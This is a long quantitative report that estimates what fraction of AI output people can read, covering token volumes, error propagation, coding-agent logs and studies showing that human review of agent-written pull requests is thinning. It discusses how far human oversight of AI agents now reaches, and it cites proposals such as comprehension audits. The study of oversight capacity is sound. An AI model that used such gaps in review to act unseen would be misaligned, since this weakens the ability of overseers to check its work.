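Hidden reasoning, which few people outside the laboratories can read, makes up about 45% of output, or 16 trillion tokens a day. If these laboratories' models produced all of it, their 10,000 employees could read about one token in 10,000 by reading all day.

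### How much output is there for each user?

ChatGPT alone had 910 million weekly users in January 2026, according to Thompson, so a billion is a reasonable round number for people who use AI regularly. Divided evenly among them, 35 trillion tokens a day is 35,000 each, which would take 1.8 hours to read. Given the range for the output share, the reading time could be anywhere from 45 minutes to five and a half hours. Reading only the visible output, 14,000 tokens each, would take about 45 minutes.

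Records from one company that hosts models give a comparable average. *A Year in LLM Serving* (Nixon, Durbin and colleagues, 2026) covers every text request the company handled between April 2025 and April 2026. The models wrote 2.52 trillion tokens for 314,970 users, or about 22,000 per user per day, which would take a little over an hour to read. But most users sent relatively few requests, and a small number sent a great many. Some of the heaviest "users" were probably automated applications or services that pass on requests for other people.

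An average is a poor guide to a typical user's volume when a few people account for much of the total. The concentration can be fairly mild. For example, on a hospital tool for searching patient records, the 20% of users who gave it the most tasks per active day accounted for 62% of the tokens, according to *Real-World Adoption, Use, and Governance of an LLM-Based Electronic Health Record Search* (2026). On average, each of them used about six times as many tokens as each of the other users.

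Token use can also be extremely uneven. SemiAnalysis reports that staff at Meta used more than 60 trillion tokens in 30 days, and that one person used about 280 billion. Meta has about 85,000 employees, so that person used roughly 400 times the average. An internal leaderboard encouraged heavy use, and some employees set agents to do hours of research just to climb the rankings, so presumably nobody was waiting to read the results.

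Thompson lists an OpenAI employee who used 603 billion tokens in 30 days, or about 20 billion a day. If 1% of that was output, the share assumed for agents in general, this person's agents wrote about 200 million tokens a day. Together, the 10,000 people at the frontier laboratories could read only 190 million tokens in an hour.

Among companies that buy AI from OpenAI, the gap between heavy and ordinary users is growing. OpenAI's *Enterprise signals* compares the 10% of firms that use AI most with the 10% in the middle. The top group generated 2.6 times as many output tokens per active user as the middle group in January, and later 8.3 times as many.

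Spending may be even more concentrated. The top 1% of customers bring in 80% of enterprise revenue at both OpenAI and Anthropic, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI and Anthropic Get 80% of Revenue From 1% of Customers*. This figure overstates how concentrated use is among people, because two of Anthropic's largest customers, Cursor and GitHub Copilot, are coding tools with many users of their own. No company seems to have published the same breakdown for individual users.

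If 1% of a billion users received 80% of the output, each of those 10 million people would receive 2.8 million tokens a day, which would take 147 hours to read. The other 990 million would each receive about 7,000 tokens a day, which would take 22 minutes to read.

If everyone read only their own AI output, for up to an hour a day, the lighter users could finish theirs, but the heavy users would read less than 1% of theirs. Together they would read 21% of all output. A billion people reading for a full hour a day could read 54%, but the lighter users would run out of their own output before the hour was up. "How much of their own agents' output can a team read?" covers the same problem within a single team.

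Averages per person can also hide how much of the total is text that AI writes rather than text it processes. A Chicago Booth article describes an estimate that the electricity available to AI data centres in the United States in 2028 could support 225,000 tokens a day for every person on Earth, and compares this to the length of a novel. If 5% of those tokens were output, as in the middle estimate for 2026, each person's share of AI writing would be about 11,000 tokens a day, or 35 minutes' reading.

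### Do other estimates agree?

The world total of 700 trillion tokens a day is higher than the main published alternative. The newsletter Exponential View estimated that all providers processed 40 quadrillion tokens a quarter, or about 440 trillion a day, according to Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026). The estimate appeared in May, before China's figure of 500 trillion, so growth may explain some of the difference.

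Amir (2026), in *Future generations of AI systems will continue to accelerate*, reported 5 billion tokens a second in November, or 432 trillion a day. This figure is so close to the earlier one that it may be a repeat of it. If so, it leaves out several months of growth.

The estimate also depends heavily on which products each company counts. Google's total for all its products in May was nearly four times its API figure. According to Huxiu's *中国日均Token调用量突破500万亿，统计口径与商业价值引发讨论* (2026), ByteDance's 180 trillion tokens a day may also cover all its products, which would help explain why it is so much higher than the 22 trillion for OpenAI's API. China's national total of 500 trillion is probably a broad count too, so the world total here uses it alongside Google's larger figure.

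The evidence on the output share is mixed. Output was 6.6% of the tokens in the records Nixon and colleagues studied. If that share held worldwide, AI would produce 46 trillion output tokens a day. But requests shifted towards longer inputs and shorter replies over the year, so the share at the end was probably below the yearly average.

Epoch AI estimated Google's output by assuming 1,000 output tokens for every 8,000 input tokens, which makes output 11% of the total. It based this partly on OpenRouter's average request, which it gives as about 6,000 input tokens and 800 output tokens. But Aubakirova and colleagues, whom Epoch AI used as the source for those averages, put the output at about 400 tokens, which makes it 6% of the total.

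OpenAI's data suggest an even lower output share. Its coding agent Codex wrote 63% of the combined output tokens from Codex and ChatGPT among organisations, and 16.5% among individuals, according to Axios' *AI agents are here for real this time* (2026). If output is 1% of the tokens Codex processes and 15% of those ChatGPT processes, then for every 100 output tokens at an organisation, Codex would have processed 6,300 tokens and ChatGPT about 250. The combined output share would then be 1.5% for organisations and, by the same calculation, 4.5% for individuals. Applied worldwide, these shares would give 11 trillion to 32 trillion output tokens a day.

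The 1% figure for agents is an average over very different programs. In *Tokenomics* (2026), a group of agents called ChatDev wrote small pieces of software together, and their visible output and reasoning made up 46% of all tokens in an average task. These agents started with little to read, so the logs of developers' everyday work are a better guide, but the share for other kinds of agent could be anywhere between 1% and 46%.

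The world has enough AI chips to produce the volume of text in any of these estimates. Epoch AI calculated that the world's stock of Nvidia's newest chips at the end of 2025 could produce 500 million to 20 billion output tokens a second if they all ran the open model Kimi K2.6, depending on the length of the prompts. That is 43 trillion to 1.7 quadrillion a day. Even the low end is above the middle estimate of 35 trillion, and these chips had only about 40% of the world's AI computing power. Much of China's traffic probably runs on other chips, so this check is weaker for China.

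### How the errors combine

Each of the five inputs to F has its own error. "Within a factor of 2" means that the true value is probably between half and twice the estimate. If all the errors shifted F in the same direction, they would multiply, but independent errors usually cancel in part.

The inputs to F are multiplied and divided, so their logarithms are added and subtracted. For independent errors in a sum, the standard rule is to square each one, add the squares and take the square root. Applied to the logarithms, this gives:

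combined factor = exp(√[(ln f₁)² + (ln f₂)² + … + (ln f₅)²])

Each f is the uncertainty factor for one input. The table works this out for literate adults.

| Input | Uncertainty factor f | ln f | (ln f)² | Share of the sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Output share | 2.5 | 0.92 | 0.84 | 45% |
| World total | 2 | 0.69 | 0.48 | 26% |
| Hours a day | 2 | 0.69 | 0.48 | 26% |
| Reading speed | 1.3 | 0.26 | 0.07 | 4% |
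| Number of readers | 1.1 | 0.10 | 0.01 | under 1% |
| Sum | | | 1.88 | |

The square root of 1.88 is 1.37, and exp(1.37) is 3.9. Dividing and multiplying 3.0 by 3.9 gives a range from about 0.8 to 12. Literate adults could therefore have read anywhere from about three quarters of AI output to about 12 times all of it.

The factors are judgements based on the ranges in the earlier sections. For the output share, the middle value of 5% is 2.5 times the low value of 2%, and the high value of 15% is three times the middle value. Using a factor of 3 for the output share instead of 2.5 would raise the combined factor to 4.5.

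If each range has a 90% chance of containing the true value, and the errors in the logarithms follow a bell curve, then the combined range also has about a 90% chance of containing the true value. Under these assumptions, there was roughly a one in ten chance that literate adults could not have read AI output as fast as it was produced in mid-2026.

Better data on the output share would narrow the estimate. If the share were known exactly, the combined factor would fall from 3.9 to 2.8. An exact count of literate adults would make almost no difference. Even if a stricter definition of literacy made that count uncertain by a factor of 1.5, the combined factor would rise only to 4.2.

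Uncertainty about reading hours matters for estimating how much people would realistically read, but it disappears if the question is how much they could read in exactly one hour. The combined factor then falls to 3.3. If the world total and the output share were also known, only the reading speed and the number of readers would remain uncertain, and the factor would be 1.3.

For the other pools, the number of readers is a much larger source of error. The count of developers could be off by a factor of 1.6, and the count of laboratory staff by a factor of about 3. The number of people paid to judge text is a guess that could be off by a factor of 5. The other inputs have the same uncertainty factors as in the previous table, except for checking speed, which could be off by a factor of 2.2.

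| Reader pool and task | Middle estimate | Combined factor | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| All literate adults reading, 1 hour | 300% | 3.9 | 76–1,200% |
| Developers reading, 1 hour | 1.6% | 4.2 | 0.4–7% |
| Developers checking, 1 hour | 0.17% | 5.1 | 0.03–0.9% |
| People paid to judge text, reading, 8 hours | 0.4% | 8.3 | 0.05–4% |
| Laboratory staff reading, 8 hours | 0.004% | 5.8 | 0.0008–0.025% |

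Only the first range includes 100%. An error of a factor of four or five is large for most purposes, but even five times 0.17% is less than 1% of the output.

### When the errors are related

The square-root rule fails when one mistake affects two inputs. In the worst case, all five errors shift the result in the same direction, and the factors multiply to 2 × 2.5 × 2 × 1.3 × 1.1 = 14.3. Literate adults could then read as little as a fifth of AI output, or as much as 43 times its volume. The worst case is unlikely, but the errors in the world total and the output share are probably related.

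Suppose the true world total is 1,000 trillion tokens a day, and the extra 300 trillion all come from agents that write 1% of what they process. Output would rise by only 3 trillion, from 35 trillion to 38 trillion, and F would fall from 3.0 to 2.75. Correcting the total but keeping the 5% share would put output at 50 trillion and F at 2.1. In this case, the original estimate's total is too low and its output share is too high, so the two errors partly cancel.

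Missing chat traffic would have the opposite effect. Suppose everyone without a published total processes 140 trillion tokens a day in all, rather than the 70 trillion guessed, and the missing half is chat like DeepSeek's, with an output share of 22%. The world total would rise by 10%, but output would rise by 44%, to about 50 trillion tokens a day, so the output share would also be higher than originally estimated.

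The formula can include this relationship by adding 2ρ × ln f₁ × ln f₂ to the sum under the square root, where ρ is the correlation, from −1 to 1, between the errors in the logarithms of the total and the share. A correlation of −0.5 would reduce the combined factor from 3.9 to about 3, and a correlation of 0.5 would raise it to 4.9. Agents make a negative correlation more likely because they account for so much of the growth in tokens, but nobody has measured the correlation.

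Cached tokens could cause a different kind of error, because the estimate combines a total from one system with a share from another. If companies' totals leave out cached tokens, output could be about 7% of agents' tokens instead of 1%. The worldwide share would then rise to about 10% and output to 69 trillion tokens a day, which would cut F to 1.5. Counting more carefully within either system wouldn't reveal this error.

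### An estimate with a wider range

A calculation by Epoch AI has a similar structure but a much wider range. It estimated that OpenAI could deploy 7 million "digital workers", with a 90% interval from 400,000 to about 300 million. This is the number of people whose work OpenAI's hardware could match on tasks that AI can already do.

Epoch AI began by estimating how many tokens GPT-5 generated each day in about September 2025, using two methods. One method started from computing power. OpenAI had an estimated 480,000 chips' worth of capacity for running models, enough for about 10²⁵ calculations a day. Each token takes 100 billion to 600 billion calculations, so the chips could produce roughly 10 trillion to 100 trillion tokens a day.

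The other method started from usage. ChatGPT handled about 4 billion messages a day, and Epoch AI assumed 4,000 tokens for each, or 16 trillion tokens a day. Adding a quarter for the API gives 20 trillion. Epoch AI combined both methods into a median estimate of 19 trillion.

It then converted tokens into workers in two ways. The first used the speed of human thought, around 380 words a minute, which is about 240,000 tokens in an eight-hour day. Dividing 19 trillion by 240,000 gives 80 million workers. The second used the number of tokens GPT-5 needs for a software task that takes a person an hour. That number is 100,000 to 1 million, or 800,000 to 8 million for a day's work, which gives only 2.4 million to 24 million workers.

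The two conversions disagree by a factor of 3 to 33, and neither is obviously wrong. Epoch AI's interval reflects that disagreement but leaves out a third method, which compares OpenAI's computing power with that of the human brain and gives about 100,000 workers. The post describes this figure as about 500 times below its own estimate, but that estimate, 7 million, is only 70 times as large.

The 90% interval for digital workers spans a factor of 750, compared with about 16 for literate adults reading AI output. Most of the difference comes from converting tokens into human reading or thinking, because reading speed has been measured in many experiments and the amount of thinking in a token has not. If the question didn't specify whether people had to read the output or check it, the range for literate adults would be about 7% to 1,200%, a factor of about 180. Specifying the task makes the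 answer look much more certain without adding any knowledge about AI.

The digital-worker estimate also raises doubt about the middle estimate used here, 35 trillion output tokens a day worldwide. If OpenAI was producing 19 trillion a day in September 2025 and that doubled by mid-2026, OpenAI alone would have exceeded it. But 4,000 tokens is a lot for one message. At Aubakirova and colleagues' average of 400 output tokens, 4 billion replies would total only 1.6 trillion.

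Epoch AI also supports its figure of 19 trillion by comparing it with 35 trillion tokens a day "generated" by Google's models, but that figure counts tokens processed. Sam Altman's rough figure of 10 trillion a day for one company is between the two estimates for OpenAI. Such a large figure for one company suggests that 35 trillion for the world is more likely too low than too high.

### Which disclosures would help most?

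Companies could narrow the range most by publishing separate counts of input and output tokens. ByteDance and Google would be good places to start, because their 180 trillion and 105 trillion tokens a day make up about 40% of the middle estimate of the world total. Their counts would replace an assumed split with a measured one, and would be more useful if the companies also said whether they count cached tokens as input.

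OpenAI's output matters more than its share of all tokens suggests, because ChatGPT probably writes much more per token processed than coding agents do. The company already counts output tokens. *Enterprise signals* uses them to compare firms, and *How agents are transforming work* reports that OpenAI's average engineer generates 99% of their output tokens with Codex. Both give ratios without the totals. One monthly total of output tokens for ChatGPT and Codex would show whether the world's output is closer to 35 trillion tokens a day or to 100 trillion.

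Knowing how China's figure of 500 trillion tokens was calculated would still improve the estimate of the world total most. Huxiu also asks which country should count a token when a Chinese model runs on an American company's cloud, but this affects the world total only if both countries count the same token.

Even with all of these figures, the amount of visible output would still be uncertain. Companies would also have to report how much output was hidden reasoning, how much went to other programs and how much reached a person. They may not know how much reached a person through API customers, whose own software controls what is displayed. A breakdown for consumer apps alone would still help. So would the median number of output tokens per user, which would show whether a typical person receives a few minutes' or a few hours' reading a day.

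## How much of their own agents' output can a team read?

A three-person team that runs about 100 coding agents could probably read less than 1% of what the agents write, even if the team did nothing else. A typical member of OpenAI's research staff could read perhaps a few per cent of their own agents' output. The finished code is far shorter than the agents' logs, and a team could often read all of it, but studies of public software projects show that people review only part of it.

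### OpenClaw

Peter Steinberger, the OpenAI employee in Thompson's tally who used 603 billion tokens in 30 days, created OpenClaw, an open-source AI assistant that people run on their own computers. According to The Next Web's *OpenClaw creator’s $1.3 million monthly OpenAI bill reveals the real cost*, his team of three kept about 100 copies of Codex running, which made 7.6 million requests to OpenAI's models. The agents processed 20.1 billion tokens in 253,000 requests a day on average.

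If 5% of those tokens were output, the share three people could read in eight hours is:

F = (3 × 8 × 19,000) / (20.1 billion × 0.05) = 456,000 / 1.005 billion = 0.045%

That is about one token in 2,200. But the 5% output share is the middle estimate for the whole world, including chat, and is probably too high for coding agents. At 5%, the average OpenClaw request would have produced nearly 4,000 tokens, about ten times the average reply in Aubakirova and colleagues' data. At 400 tokens a request, the output share would be 0.5%.

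In other large coding jobs, output made up close to 1% of the tokens. Anthropic's Claude recently rewrote Bun, a tool for running JavaScript programs, in a different programming language, and figures from the programmer Simon Willison (2026) imply that 0.9% of the tokens were output. For one agent that wrote the core of a small operating system, the figures in msuiche's *Fable 5's 38-Minute Kernel, Part II* imply 1.5%.

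| Output share | Basis | Output, million tokens a day | Share three people could read | Full-time readers needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.13% | Peng and colleagues' developer | 26 | 1.7% | 170 |
| 0.34% | Zhu and colleagues' developers | 68 | 0.7% | 450 |
| 0.5% | 400 tokens a request | 101 | 0.45% | 660 |
| 0.9% | Bun rewrite | 181 | 0.25% | 1,200 |
| 5% | Middle estimate for the world | 1,005 | 0.045% | 6,600 |

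The number of requests supports a similar conclusion and requires no assumption about output. If the three people divided their 24 hours of reading equally among 253,000 requests, they would have a third of a second for each. Tom's Hardware reports 206,000 requests on the day Steinberger posted the figures, which would still allow less than half a second each.

Much of the agents' work is reading. They review proposed changes, scan code for security flaws, look for duplicate bug reports and watch for drops in performance, which they report to the team's chat server. The team presumably reads many of those reports and few of the logs behind them, but Steinberger's published figures don't show how much anyone reads. Volunteers can also read the project's public code, but may not be able to read the logs.

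### OpenAI's researchers

OpenAI paid Steinberger's bill, and few teams could afford the same. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) covers a whole research organisation instead of one project. By mid-August, the median researcher was using more than $600 of tokens a day at the prices OpenAI charges customers, and the 90th percentile was above $7,000. "Researcher" means anyone in the research organisation, including managers and people who build its computing systems.

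To convert dollars into tokens, we need an average price across new input, cached input and output. ITPro's *OpenAI says some researchers are blowing through $7,000 in AI tokens* cites an index that stood at $0.99 per million tokens on 5 September, the day before OpenAI's report. Steinberger's $1.3 million bill works out to $2.16 per million tokens, and the estimated cost of the Bun rewrite works out to about $2.10.

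Steinberger was paying extra for a faster service called Fast Mode. Without it, the bill would have been about $300,000, or $0.50 per million tokens. The Next Web describes this as a 70% saving, but that would leave about $390,000, or $0.65 per million.

The table assumes that 1% of the tokens were output and that each researcher reads for eight hours.

| Price per million tokens | Tokens a day for $600 | Readable share | Tokens a day for $7,000 | Readable share |
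|---|---|---|---|---|
| $0.50 | 1.2 billion | 1.3% | 14 billion | 0.11% |
| $0.99 | 610 million | 2.5% | 7.1 billion | 0.21% |
| $2.16 | 280 million | 5.5% | 3.2 billion | 0.47% |

A researcher who read for only one hour could cover an eighth of these shares. Varying both the price and the output share (from 0.34% to 5%) widens the range to 0.25–16% for the median researcher and 0.02–1.4% for the 90th percentile. OpenAI says "more than" $600 and $7,000, so the true shares would be somewhat lower.

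The price of output also limits how much text the money could have bought. Claude Fable 5.2, one of the strongest public models, costs $40 per million output tokens, according to Willison. At that price, $600 buys at most 15 million output tokens, even if input is free, so one person could read at least 1% of that output in a working day. If OpenAI's output price were half as high, the minimum would be 0.5%.

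OpenAI reports that agents run for 3.1 eight-hour workdays for every human workday. That is 24.8 hours, or about one agent running around the clock for each person at work. Before June 2026, the agents' total running time was less than the researchers' working time.

The agent in msuiche's account wrote 130 to 180 tokens a second, while an average adult reads about five. At that speed, the agent would produce 12 million to 16 million tokens in 24.8 hours of work. One person could read about 1% of that in eight hours. A person could read a larger share of the output from agents that often wait for tests or experiments to finish, because those agents write less per hour.

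Individual use varies widely around these averages. *The Shift to Agentic AI* (Johnston, Holtz and colleagues, 2026) covers everyone at OpenAI, including its lawyers and recruiters. On 11 June, the median employee had agents running for 2.5 hours. Employees at the 99th percentile averaged about 71 hours of agent work a day. Nearly 29% of OpenAI's users ran five or more agents at once at some point that week, while about two thirds of users outside the company never ran more than one at a time.

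OpenAI also found that, over six months, researchers intervened at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that would have taken a person four to eight hours. An AI classifier made these judgements, and OpenAI excluded tasks whose outcome was uncertain.

An intervention doesn't show that anyone read the log. Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield (2026), in *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research*, point out that counts of interventions do not distinguish people who understood the code from people who only reacted to a bad result. For example, a researcher can see that an experiment failed and type "try again" after reading one line of the log.

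### The finished code and the logs

An agent writes much more than it delivers. Its log can contain reasoning, commands, abandoned attempts and code that it later replaces. A coding job delivers only the code that remains. Three projects published both their output tokens and the size of the result, so we can compare the two by counting each line of code as ten tokens.

| | Operating system kernel | C compiler | Bun rewrite |
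|---|---|---|---|
| Lines of code | 5,100 | 100,000 | 1 million |
| Tokens in the code | 51,000 | 1 million | 10 million |
| Output tokens | 407,000 | 140 million | 690 million |
| Code as a share of output | 13% | 0.7% | 1.4% |
| Hours to read the code | 3 | 53 | 530 |
| Hours to check the code | 26 | 500 | 5,000 |
| Hours to read all output | 21 | 7,400 | 36,000 |

One person could read the compiler in less than two working weeks and check it in about three months. Reading everything the agents wrote to produce it would take nearly four years of working days. These ratios are rough, because msuiche says almost all of the kernel agent's output was code, but the agent wrote eight times as many tokens as 5,100 lines should contain. Either its lines were unusually long or it discarded a lot of code.

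The compiler figures come from Carlini's *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes*, which describes an Anthropic experiment where 16 agents worked for two weeks with little supervision. He reports 2 billion input tokens, which would make output 6.5% of the total. But the project cost about $9 per million tokens, more than four times Bun's rate, so the input figure probably excludes cached text.

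Carlini's account also describes two problems that a reader would find in different places. The compiler can't produce the small program that starts Linux on an ordinary PC, so it hands that step to an existing compiler, GCC. Someone who read the finished code could find this shortcut. Separately, an agent accidentally ran a command that shut down its own process. A supervisor might want to know about that kind of mistake, but the compiler's code would show no sign of it.

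Reading the logs properly would take longer than the table suggests, because a log also contains what the tools returned. A command such as "run the tests" means little without the results. The Bun agents took in 5.9 billion tokens of uncached input, so a complete set of logs might hold up to 6.6 billion tokens of distinct text, nearly ten times the output alone.

Even the finished code may arrive faster than people can check it. The Pragmatic Engineer's *What can we learn from Bun's rapid Rust rewrite with AI?* reports that the agents converted 535,496 lines of the old code in about two days. At 200 lines an hour, checking that many lines in two eight-hour days would take about 170 people. Instead, AI reviewers examined each change twice for faults, and the team relied on a test suite that makes a million separate checks. Anthropic began using the new version in its own coding product in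 June, and "barely anyone noticed", according to an account Willison quotes.

### How much do people review in practice?

Bodkin and colleagues measured this in public software projects as part of a proposal for testing whether researchers understand AI-written work. Their data cover 2,135 repositories from 224 organisations, of which 179 are prominent AI developers. The other 45 are larger organisations, for which they counted only projects labelled as AI. They compared January to March 2024, before coding agents were in common use, with the three quarters from October 2025 to June 2026. Each of the four quarters had between 54,000 and 162,000 merged pull requests.

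They sorted the pull requests into three groups. The first came from 42 "fleet" accounts that had each merged at least 300 pull requests in a single quarter and were probably using automation. Pull requests from all other accounts formed two groups, one with traces of AI, such as a coding agent's signature, and one without. A pull request counted as reviewed if a person other than its author had formally reviewed it within eight weeks. The comment rate counts people's comments on specific lines of the reviewed code, up to 20 per reviewer on each pull request.

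| | January–March 2024 | October 2025 | June 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewed, no AI traces | 77% | 82% | 79% |
| Reviewed, AI traces | none found | 71% | 71% |
| Reviewed, fleet accounts | 49% | 43% | 20% |
| Comments per 1,000 lines, no AI traces | 4.0 | 2.9 | 1.8 |
| Comments per 1,000 lines, AI traces | none found | 2.2 | 1.4 |
| Comments per 1,000 lines, fleet accounts | 1.8 | 0.8 | 0.8 |

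People reviewed most pull requests throughout, but commented much less per line, mostly because there was more code. Excluding the fleet accounts, reviewers wrote about 18,000 line comments a month in early 2024 and about 37,000 in June 2026, while the reviewed code grew from 4.5 million lines a month to 21 million.

Reviewed pull requests also grew, from an average of 366 lines added or deleted in early 2024 to about 600 by June 2026 for those without AI traces and 770 for those with them. Comments per reviewed pull request fell only from about 1.45 to 1.1. But at 200 lines an hour, checking 770 lines would take nearly four hours, and few reviewers probably spend that long.

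The steep fall in reviews for fleet accounts is partly due to new projects entering the data. In projects that were active in every quarter studied, people reviewed 44% of fleet pull requests in June 2026, compared with about 49% in early 2024. The gap between code with and without AI traces disappears when projects are weighted by their number of regular contributors instead of pull requests, so a few very busy projects account for much of that gap.

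Fewer comments don't necessarily mean less reading. For example, AI reviewers may catch small errors before a person looks. The line counts include generated files, which few people would read anyway. Many AI tools leave no trace, so the group without traces certainly contains some AI-written code, and the 17% of pull requests with traces in the last quarter is a minimum for the share that contain AI-written code.

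Other studies find less human review, partly because they count it differently. *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (2026) found that 71% of agents' pull requests had received some review, but in 58% of those, the only reviewers were other AI systems. People therefore helped review about 30% of all the agents' pull requests. About a quarter of the comments people wrote were instructions to an agent.

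In *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World*, the average project merged 34.5% of its agent pull requests and 30.5% of its human ones without human review. By this measure, agents have made only a small difference, because projects were already merging a lot of code that nobody else had reviewed.

When a developer tells an agent to write some code, reads the result and merges it, the review is independent only if the agent counts as the code's author. If the agent is a tool, the developer is the author and nobody else has reviewed the code. Submitters often merge agent-written code themselves. According to *Let's Make Every Pull Request Meaningful* (2026), they did so for 78% of successful agent pull requests, compared with 58% of human ones.

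People also read some agent output before any public record of it exists. *Why Are Agentic Pull Requests Merged or Rejected?* (2026) examined 364 merged agent pull requests by hand and found a visible human contribution, either feedback to the agent or changes by a reviewer, in only 15%. Such contributions appeared in 29 of 49 pull requests from GitHub's Copilot but 1 of 167 from Codex. Codex users may have been less careful, or they may have corrected the code on their own computers before submitting it.

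### Teams that no longer review every change

The companies that build coding agents report a similar shortage of reviewers. Fortune (2026) reported that review became the next bottleneck at Anthropic once AI was writing the code. Anthropic now has several copies of Claude review each pull request, and a person still gives final approval. Bodkin and colleagues quote the OpenAI researcher Daniel Selsam as saying "I myself barely look at raw code anymore".

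*Harness engineering* (Lopopolo, 2026) describes an OpenAI team that went further. Its three engineers, later seven, had Codex write an internal product of about a million lines in five months, and they merged about 1,500 pull requests. People could review these but didn't have to, and agents did almost all of the reviewing.

Three engineers could have read the whole product as it grew. Its million lines are about 10 million tokens, which would have taken each engineer 1.7 hours per working day to read. Checking the code at 200 lines an hour would have taken about twice the total hours they worked.

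The logs were much harder to keep up with. The team later used more than 1 billion tokens a day, according to Latent Space's *Extreme Harness Engineering for Token Billionaires*. If 1% of those tokens were output, the agents wrote about as much each day as the entire million-line product, and seven engineers reading full time could have read about a tenth of each day's output. Lopopolo said in the podcast that most human review now happens after the code is merged.

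The team also spent every Friday cleaning up poor AI-written code until it gave that job to agents. Lopopolo writes that people can review most of the resulting pull requests in under a minute. An average adult can read about 30 lines of code in a minute, or check about three.

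## How fast is the fraction shrinking?

AI output is probably growing about fivefold a year, while the number of people who can read grows by about 1%. The fraction that all literate adults could read therefore falls by about 80% a year, or by half every five months. At that rate, AI will write more than they could read in an hour a day by about February 2027, and more than they could read in all their waking hours by the end of October 2028. These dates could easily be wrong by a year, mainly because agents are changing the share of reported tokens that is output.

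### Why output decides the trend

The readable fraction F is reading capacity divided by output, so its growth rate is the difference between the two growth rates:

growth of F = growth of capacity − growth of output

The subtraction works for continuous growth rates, which are the natural logarithms of the yearly multiples. World population grows by about 0.9% a year and the literacy rate rises slowly, so capacity grows by a factor of about 1.01 each year. If output grows fivefold in a year, the continuous growth rate of F is ln 1.01 − ln 5 = 0.01 − 1.61 = −1.60. After a year, F is e^−1.60, or 20%, of what it was.

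Smaller groups of readers can grow faster, but this makes little difference. SlashData's count of professional developers grew by about 19% a year. If that continued, the fraction developers could read would fall by 76% a year instead of 80%. Even if the frontier laboratories doubled their staff every year, the fraction their staff could read would still fall by 60% a year.

### Doubling times

A series doubles in 12 × ln 2 / ln(annual growth factor) months. The table applies this formula to the totals that Google and Chinese organisations have reported.

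| Tokens processed | Period | Growth over the period | Growth per year | Doubling time, months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google, all products | May 2024 to May 2025 | 49-fold | 49-fold | 2.1 |
| Google, all products | May 2025 to May 2026 | 6.7-fold | 6.7-fold | 4.4 |
| Google, all products | October 2025 to May 2026 | 2.5-fold | 4.7-fold | 5.4 |
| Google's API | Third quarter 2025 to third quarter 2026 | 4.6-fold | 4.6-fold | 5.5 |
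| China, official series | Early 2024 to end of 2025 | 1,000-fold | 32-fold | 2.4 |
| China, official series | End of 2025 to March 2026 | 1.4-fold | 3.8-fold | 6.2 |
| China, March and June figures from different sources | March to June 2026 | 3.6-fold | 160-fold | 1.6 |

Google's token total doubled between its May and July 2025 announcements and has grown more slowly since. Epoch AI estimated Google's growth at around tenfold a year in May 2026, but the company's own totals for that year show 6.7-fold growth.

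The API series shows no clear slowdown. Its quarterly increases, calculated from the rounded figures, were 43%, 60%, 38% and 45%. Alphabet, Google's parent company, put the latest increase at 40%, according to Rijo. At that quarterly rate, volume would grow 3.8-fold in a year.

Very short periods give unreliable rates. OpenRouter's traffic grew by 4.7% in one week of June 2026, according to 东方财富网's *18.81万亿Token！中国大模型周调用量连续八周领跑* (2026). At that rate, it would grow 11-fold in a year. But traffic to the Chinese models in that week's ranking grew by only 2.1%, which would triple it in a year. Pichai said the number of tokens processed by Google's internal developer tools had been doubling every few weeks. If that pace had continued from May, these tools alone would have processed more by the end of September than all of Google's products did in May.

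### China's jump from 140 trillion to 500 trillion

The 160-fold rate for China probably reflects a change in what was counted, because the March and June figures come from different sources.

Such a jump is also hard to explain by growth in China's computing capacity. Xinhua's *1일 평균 사용량 140조 개 이상...中 토큰 경제, 新 성장 동력으로 부상* (2026) reports that the country's AI computing capacity grew by 177% in the year to June 2026, or about 29% a quarter. For tokens to grow 3.6-fold in the same quarter, each unit of capacity would have had to process 2.8 times as many. Since 71.4% of China's computing facilities were in use in June, higher use of existing machines could explain this only if they had been mostly idle in March. Smaller models and cached text could also raise tokens per machine, though probably not that much in three months.

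The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology's figure of nearly fourfold growth in the six months to June is easier to believe, because it requires 2.4 times as many tokens from each unit of capacity in twice the time. But it still amounts to nearly 16-fold growth a year. CGTN's *China's token consumption to reach 100 quadrillion in 2026, says report* (2026) describes a forecast for China that is only 4.7 times the official total for 2025.

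To estimate growth in the world total, we can repeat the mid-2026 calculation for a year earlier. In mid-2025, China processed 30 trillion tokens a day and Google processed 32 trillion. Adding a guessed 6 trillion for OpenAI's API and two thirds of Google's total for everyone else gives 89 trillion. The middle estimate for mid-2026, 700 trillion, is about eight times that. The low estimate for 2026, which leaves out everyone else, implies 4.4-fold growth.

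### Does output grow as fast as the total?

Output tokens equal total tokens multiplied by the output share, so output grows more slowly than the total when that share falls. For example, if the total grew eightfold while the share fell from 8% to 5%, output would grow fivefold.

Agents lower output's share of all tokens because they reread so much input. Epoch AI's calculations use three kinds of request, each producing 1,000 output tokens. An ordinary request has 8,000 input tokens, so output is 11% of its total. The two agent requests have 25,000 and 128,000 input tokens, which reduces output to 4% and 0.8%. If the world's average request changed from the shortest kind to the longest, the fall in output's share would cancel about 20 months of fivefold annual growth in total tokens.

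OpenRouter's traffic may already be changing this fast. Agents' share of its tokens roughly tripled between December 2025 and June 2026. If output is 1% of agents' tokens and 15% of all others, output's share of all tokens fell from 12% to 6% in those six months. If total tokens were growing fivefold a year, they would have increased 2.2-fold in that time, but output would have risen by only 13%.

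That result is probably too low for the world as a whole, because so many of OpenRouter's customers are programmers. It implies that non-agent traffic hardly grew in those six months, but daily requests in the Gemini app grew more than sevenfold in the year to May. The shift to agents also slows output growth only until agents process nearly all tokens. After that, output's share of all tokens stays close to its share of agents' tokens, and output grows as fast as the total again. If output's share worldwide fell from 5% to 1%, that would cancel exactly one year of fivefold growth in total tokens.

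Reasoning pushes the output share up, but less strongly. Reasoning makes up about 45% of output, so doubling it for the same tasks would raise output by 45%. At fivefold growth a year, output rises that much in less than three months.

Fivefold is still a reasonable working estimate of output growth, although the evidence for a falling share makes a lower rate more likely than a higher one. The rate is probably between 2.5-fold and tenfold.

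### When would output pass reading capacity?

The projections start from 35 trillion output tokens a day in mid-June 2026 and assume that reading capacity grows by 1% a year. The time until output equals capacity is:

years = ln(F today) / (ln(growth of output) − 0.01)

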